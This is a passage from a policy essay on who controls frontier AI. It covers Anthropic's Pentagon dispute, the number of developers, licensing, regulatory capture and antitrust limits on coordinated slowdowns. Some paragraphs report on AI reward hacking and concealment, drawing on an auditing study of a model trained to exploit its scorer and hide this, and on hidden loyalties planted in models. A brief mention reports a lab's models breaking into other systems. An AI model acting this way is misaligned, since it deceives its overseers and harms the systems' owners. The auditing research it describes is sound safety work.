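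Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging. Anthropic couldn't cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, so the order hurt the United States too. But he warned that the United States could use access to AI as leverage. This protection for Britain would also disappear if developers learned to check their users' nationality, and the June order gave them a strong reason to do so.

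More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including people from Nvidia and Adobe, also signed a letter asking the government to lift the order and apply its rules transparently. Nvidia and Anthropic, usually on opposite sides, were on the same side here. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

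### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Trump administration had already fought over who controls the use of a model. In early 2026 they were renegotiating a military contract, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February Amodei publicly refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

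The talks failed. Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and in March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Governments usually reserve that label for firms connected with foreign adversaries, and Hegseth was reportedly the first to apply it publicly to an American one. Anthropic called the designation "unprecedented and unlawful" (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*) and challenged it in two courts. News Anyway reports that a federal judge paused the designation, but an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it. The main case was still going on in July.

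Anthropic's two exceptions closely match the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Mass surveillance once needed many people to watch and listen, and killing needed soldiers, some of whom would refuse. When a supplier withholds AI for these jobs, they still depend partly on people who could refuse.

The Pentagon also has a reasonable case. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, and most people wouldn't want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars the army may fight. A company that could veto lawful military decisions would have the kind of power that supporters of open development object to. The objection is weaker if the company only declines to sell, since the government can buy from another company.

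It could in this case. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal would have mattered far more if it had been the only developer, but a sole developer would probably be part of the government or under its close control, with little freedom to refuse. The government went well beyond choosing another supplier when it used the label to punish Anthropic for refusing, but Anthropic could challenge that in court. Judges may be a more dependable check than a rival developer, as long as they can act before the damage is done.

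### How many developers would be enough

More developers make it likelier that somebody will expose an abuse, but also likelier that somebody will help with it. Suppose a leader wants AI for an illegitimate purpose and needs one willing developer. If each of n developers independently refuses with probability r, the chance that all of them refuse is

rⁿ

Now suppose that one developer has hidden a loyalty in its model, and that each of its n − 1 rivals would independently discover and expose it with probability q. The chance that at least one does so is

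1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses 80% for r and 30% for q. Both are invented.

| Developers | All refuse to help | A rival exposes the hidden loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 30% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 33% | 76% |
| 10 | 11% | 96% |

Going from one developer to five raises the chance of exposure by 76 percentage points, while going from five to ten raises it by only 20. As developers are added, the chance that all of them refuse keeps falling and the risk of accidents grows. Together, these effects make a fair case for a handful of developers rather than one or fifty, but the figures aren't enough to determine whether three would be better than eight.

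Developers are less independent than these formulas assume. Most of the leading ones answer to the same president, and several share investors or buy the same chips. A licensing office would give officials another way to pressure all of them at once. Five developers who need the same official's permission may therefore catch each other's mistakes quite well but do little to restrain the government. Developers in more than one country would be a better check on any single government, though a British or French developer would first have to get near the frontier.

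Rivals also need to be close in ability. A company two years behind the leader may not understand the leader's model well enough to find anything wrong with it, and can't offer customers a real alternative.

The market may not support many such rivals. Forethought observes that two projects can both cover their costs if total revenue is more than double the cost of one. By the same reasoning, $300 billion of revenue could support five projects that cost $60 billion each, though competition would lower prices, so the real number would probably be smaller. Even so, rising costs suggest that there will be few developers, but not necessarily only one.

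### Checks on a few developers

Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties if they had enough access. Marks and colleagues tested how much access matters in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They asked four teams that didn't know the hidden objective to investigate. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

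That suggests audits can work, but probably only with deep access. A real plotter would also work harder to hide the evidence than researchers running an exercise, and might choose the auditors.

A developer or a national project can also divide power internally. One group could train the model, another could set the rules for its behaviour, and a third could keep records of every instruction the model received, so that a plotter would need accomplices in all three. Forethought suggests a larger division for a single project, which would do only the main training and safety tests and would have to share models close to its best with several private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and compete for customers, which would keep much of the benefit of competition.

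However, the project could stop obeying these rules. A company that raises its prices loses customers to its rivals even if nobody enforces a rule, but a project without rivals shares its models only because the law requires it, and the people running it may be able to change or ignore that law. Forethought says it has seen no plan nearly strong enough to deal with this. Separation of powers inside one organisation therefore works best when strong institutions outside it, such as courts and a legislature, can still punish a breach.

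If there are several developers, Forethought proposes limiting how far one can pull ahead. The leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" of its best one, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, buyers would get models about a year old. If AI research accelerated that growth to a thousandfold a year, the models would be about four months old but just as far behind in effective compute. Each sale would also create another place where the weights could be stolen. The leader could instead sell cheap access to the models over the internet, which would keep the weights safer, but the leader could more easily cut rivals off.

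Allies face the same choice. A promise of access would have been worth little to Britain in June, because the United States could have withdrawn it. A copy of the weights on British computers would have kept working, but the United States would have had to trust Britain to keep it secure.

Shared control would protect allies better than shared access. The satellite network Intelsat, which MacAskill and Hadshar recommended as a model for AGI, is a precedent. Under its first agreement, in 1964, the American member held about 61% of the votes, so it couldn't be outvoted, but major decisions also needed the support of partners with another 12.5%. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, described as work in progress, for a project run by several governments. Washington's refusal to exempt even Britain for a few weeks suggests that it would be reluctant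 to give allies a vote.

### What open weights behind the frontier can check

Outsiders can already use open-weight models that trail the leaders by three to eight months, without anyone's permission. This gives them something like what the weight-selling rule would give rival developers. A British company could have used one of these models to keep working throughout the American order, with somewhat worse results. A government also gains less by threatening targets that it knows have a decent substitute.

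But even someone who has a model's weights needs many servers to use them on a large scale. This is why Amodei called open models only a partial remedy for AI's tendency to concentrate economic power. If a newspaper has one server that can run a model and a company has 100,000, the company can do 100,000 times as much work with the same weights.

One server running an open-weight model is enough for some purposes. A newspaper could use it to search leaked documents for evidence of corruption, and a small charity could use it to prepare a lawsuit against a ministry. But it is nearly useless against a government that runs millions of copies of a model to watch its citizens or design weapons. Open weights therefore do more to help people expose and resist ordinary abuses than to stop a group that already has most of the computing power. If AI research sped up sharply, even a six-month lag could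 leave outsiders much further behind than it does now.

Amodei has a commercial reason to play down open models, but his point about compute is still right. It also applies to his own company, which has far more computing power than almost any of its customers. Spreading power would require spreading chips and data centres as well as model weights, and dictators could buy those chips too.

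## Whether licensing would protect the companies already ahead

Licensing could also help the leading companies by making it too slow or expensive for newcomers to compete. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), which takes his side. In August 2026 he said that the US agencies that approve aircraft and medicines take years to review new products, and that he expected an AI agency to do the same.

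Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The FTC enforces competition law with the Justice Department, but Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

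Amodei replies that the rules he favours burden large developers and exempt small ones. Whether that exemption is enough to avoid protecting the leading companies depends on how a rule keeps rivals out.

### Costs, delays and standards

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece that supports Sacks, cites the US airline industry as a warning. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. But the board rejected applicants on grounds of economic need rather than safety. Applicants had to show that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, has certified airlines' safety since 1958 and doesn't limit how many can pass.

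Officials can license any number of AI developers if they ask only whether each one is careful. But if they also ask whether there is room for another developer, the existing ones have a reason to argue that there isn't. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against a licence meant to keep the field small than against one that only sets a standard.

A standard can still favour large companies, because some of the cost of meeting it is the same whatever a company's size. Townhall objects that audits are a fixed cost, which large companies can easily afford and startups cannot. It prefers legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does. But a company can't pay damages greater than its total assets, so liability alone would do little to deter a small developer from risking a catastrophe.

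Waiting for a license can cost a developer more than the paperwork does. A startup that spends $80 million a year and waits six months for permission to sell its only model would spend $40 million before it had anything to sell. A leading lab could keep selling its previous model during the same wait.

However, the first company to do something new may wait longest for approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring out a new type of high-risk medical device in America waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than the companies that followed it. Approvals were faster once the regulator had published clear guidelines. By analogy, Anthropic or OpenAI would spend months helping an AI regulator learn how to assess new systems, and later applicants would benefit. Stern also found that small companies were less likely to go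 first, probably because they had less money to sustain them through a long wait. A slow regulator could therefore hurt the leaders and still discourage a startup from trying to overtake them.

Companies can also gain by influencing the standard. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model passes it. A rule can also exclude open-weight models without mentioning them. For example, if every developer had to be able to withdraw its model after release, only closed labs could comply. That rule might be sensible for a model that could help start a pandemic, but it would still protect closed labs from competition.

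The choice of evaluators raises a similar problem. Sacks says METR, which Amodei suggested as an embedded evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A government could choose the evaluators itself, but few people know how to examine a frontier model, and many of them have worked at the labs or for nonprofits with the same donors.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, some of the harshest criticism came from people who wanted stricter regulation. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" and promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks the draft fell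 well short of the strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should come first. The bill exempts most of Anthropic's smaller rivals, which makes it less likely that the company was trying to burden them. Anthropic would more plausibly benefit from a weak federal law that replaced stronger state ones.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The first frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began to enforce in May 2018, is the best-studied comparison.

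Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) examined more than 27,000 popular websites before and after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began. It counted the outside companies that supplied each site with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to drop small suppliers, which raised market concentration by 17% on an index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares. That is about how much the index would rise if seven equal companies became six. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

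Another study found a larger effect on new products. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. The law applied to the whole store at once, so other changes at the time may explain part of the fall.

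These results support Sacks's general point that a well-meant law can help large companies. But the GDPR applies to businesses of nearly every size, whereas most frontier AI proposals exempt small developers. Even so, an exemption might not protect small developers from wary customers. In the website study, sites may have dropped small suppliers because the suppliers seemed legally risky, whatever they spent on compliance. A hospital might likewise refuse to buy from an AI developer that had no official certificate, even if the law didn't require one. Letting exempt developers take the tests voluntarily, at a subsidised price, would help.

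### One fixed cost at four companies

Suppose audits, tests and reports cost every covered developer $10 million a year (an invented figure). The table shows this cost as a share of the developer's AI spending, first under a rule that covers everyone and then under one that covers only developers that spend at least $1 billion a year.

| Yearly AI spending | Share without a threshold | Share with a threshold |
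|---|---|---|
| $80 million (startup) | 12.5% | 0% |
| $800 million (mid-sized developer) | 1.25% | 0% |
| $1 billion (just covered) | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion (leading lab) | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without a threshold, the fixed cost is 250 times as large a share of the startup's spending as of the leading lab's. With one, no developer pays more than the fixed cost divided by the threshold, which here is 1% of its budget. Anthropic's proposed criteria also cover developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue, for which $10 million is less than 2% of revenue. Costs of this size wouldn't keep a serious competitor out. A requirement to protect model weights from foreign spies might cost far more, and then even a company well above the threshold could struggle.

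A threshold based only on compute would protect startups much less. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100 chip, with the chips running at 40% of their rated speed, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which the startup in the table could afford. Published accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill describe a permit threshold of 10²⁵ operations and no exemption for developers with little money. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore more convincing against that bill than against Anthropic's proposals, even though the bill's sponsors are critical of the big labs.

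Sacks made the same complaint about Anthropic's draft in October. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that many companies will pass 10²⁵ operations as computing gets cheaper. But if the draft keeps the financial conditions in Anthropic's framework, it will cover few startups.

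### A company about to cross the line

A developer that spends $995 million a year might delay adding $10 million of research. The extra research would take it over the $1 billion threshold and bring $10 million in compliance costs, in effect doubling the cost of the research.

Many French labour rules start to apply when a company has 50 employees, and for decades some companies have stayed below that size to avoid them. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of companies just below the threshold in data from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

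A successful AI developer would probably hesitate less to cross the threshold than a French manufacturer. If its spending doubles every year, it passes the threshold within days, and saving 1% of its budget isn't worth halting its growth. The compliance work may be harder for it than the cost, because it needs specialist staff and a first audit while it is trying to grow. Its owners might prefer to sell the company to a leading lab, which already has a compliance department. An exemption meant to help small competitors could then lead to large ones buying them.

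Legislators can reduce the step up in duties at the threshold by adding duties gradually, as the FRONTIER Act does, or by giving a growing company a year to comply. Neither measure helps much if the company needs a licence to cross the threshold. Even with enough money and staff, it would have to stop growing until officials approved the licence. If officials have decided that five developers are enough, every other company must stay below the threshold permanently.

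### What each company stands to gain

Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. When Washington was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models in July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone weighing in had a business interest in preventing the ban.

| Company | Position | How it could profit | What doesn't fit |
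|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Lawmakers shouldn't restrict open models prematurely | More people buy chips to build and run models | It also invests in closed labs |
| Anthropic | Every sufficiently capable model should pass mandatory tests | Open-weight rivals may fail tests that closed models pass | It opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, which would protect its sales |
| OpenAI and Google | Both signed the July letter late | Governments may be less inclined to interfere with any model, including theirs | Free models push down the price of closed ones |
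| Meta | Open models should spread power widely | Free models hurt rivals that live by selling access | It keeps its own best model closed |
| Microsoft | It helped to organise the July letter | It can run and resell cheaper models | It owns roughly 27% of OpenAI |

On the day of the letter, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the labs with closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown on open weights. Axios adds that restrictions could also hurt these labs, because higher prices might slow the adoption of AI. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may also have signed because it worried about a government that decides which models companies can offer, having just worked "very closely" with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, OpenAI signed partly to protect its closed models.

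Customers mostly want lower prices. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, which signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Microsoft's position is more complicated because it also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, according to aicentral.

### Nvidia's investments and Hugging Face

OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips, and users of open-weight models could replace some of the business Nvidia would lose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reports that Huang put open models' share at a quarter of all tokens early in 2026.

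Nvidia has nevertheless invested in both of those labs. In July it also invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the secretive company led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Nvidia gains from having many well-funded developers, whether or not they publish their weights.

Nvidia's largest investment in openness is its purchase of Hugging Face, which it announced in September. About $11.9 billion of the $12.93 billion price would go to Hugging Face's investors, and up to $1 billion would go toward retaining employees, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to other companies' hardware and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it.

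The Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report. In late October the purchase was still pending, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have also looked at whether Nvidia offered more of its AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but if Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could make models that suit its chips easier to find without restricting anyone's right to publish.

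A market can have many model developers and still depend on a few companies. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that Britain's competition authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Rejecting a licensing requirement for AI would leave all of these in place.

### When an interest should lower trust

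An argument can be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Nvidia would sell more chips if defenders ran their own models, but Hugging Face did need such a model in July. Anthropic would benefit if open-weight developers had to pass hard tests, but nobody can recall published weights. A reader can check both of these facts without trusting either company.

Interest matters more when the reader has to take the speaker's word. How much a statement tells us depends on how much likelier the speaker is to make it if it is true:

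odds after = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. An independent researcher would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the researcher raises its probability to 80%. A company that profits from the claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the company raises its probability only to about 51%. The company's statement is very weak evidence for the claim, though it isn't evidence against it.

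Statements against a company's own interest are stronger evidence than self-serving ones. If a company would admit something damaging 30% of the time when it is true and 3% of the time when it is false, an admission raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 91%. Huang's concession that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China is therefore good evidence, as is Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's count of the Claude exchanges it links to Moonshot and Nvidia's assurances about what it would do with Hugging Face deserve more caution.

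### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law complicates any plan that relies on the companies instead of a regulator. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a promise by several labs to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing safe harbours only partly protect such cooperation.

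A safety motive may not be a legal defence for restricting competition. A US society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the problem for AI in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mainly under European law. One of their examples was OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. European law can allow an agreement that restricts competition if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short joint pause to fix a particular security flaw might be allowed. An open-ended limit on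 pace would be harder to justify, especially if every leading lab joined, although that is when it would do the most for safety.

The European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions more than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The carmakers had been working together on technology to reduce emissions. AI labs with a common safety standard could similarly be tempted to treat it as a maximum.

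Amodei's call of 12 September for coordination prompted a lawsuit within a week. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in California on behalf of other customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to an agreement. They argue that the law doesn't let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed. Several chief executives praised one essay on the same day, which looks suspicious, but they could each have reached that view independently, and none promised a particular delay.

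Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies had already been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. None had asked by 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption by 7 October.

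Officials of both parties doubt that an exemption is necessary. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under President Biden, said existing law was adequate. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical details of cyberattacks, but warns that it may not cover agreements about the pace of development or release timing. The labs can therefore warn each other about a dangerous flaw with fairly little legal risk, but probably can't agree to wait six months before training the next model.

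Better guidance might settle some of the cases in between. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts in November about coordinated slowdowns. Most rejected an exemption but wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One warned of industries that had set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber represents businesses, and its respondents were anonymous, but their answers fit what the officials had said. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a bill to stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security.

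Even cooperation on security can hurt competitors. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, which means training on the models' outputs. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's competition division, wouldn't discuss that case but said his staff watched for unlawful collaboration in AI (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). If the three labs shared lists of suspicious customers, a small American developer that trained on their models' outputs could lose access to all three at once.

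A law that made every frontier developer wait would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement. But it would again raise the question of who wrote the law. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules from "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". The companies don't need a waiver to lobby for a law together, though. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, when it ruled in favour of railways that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry.
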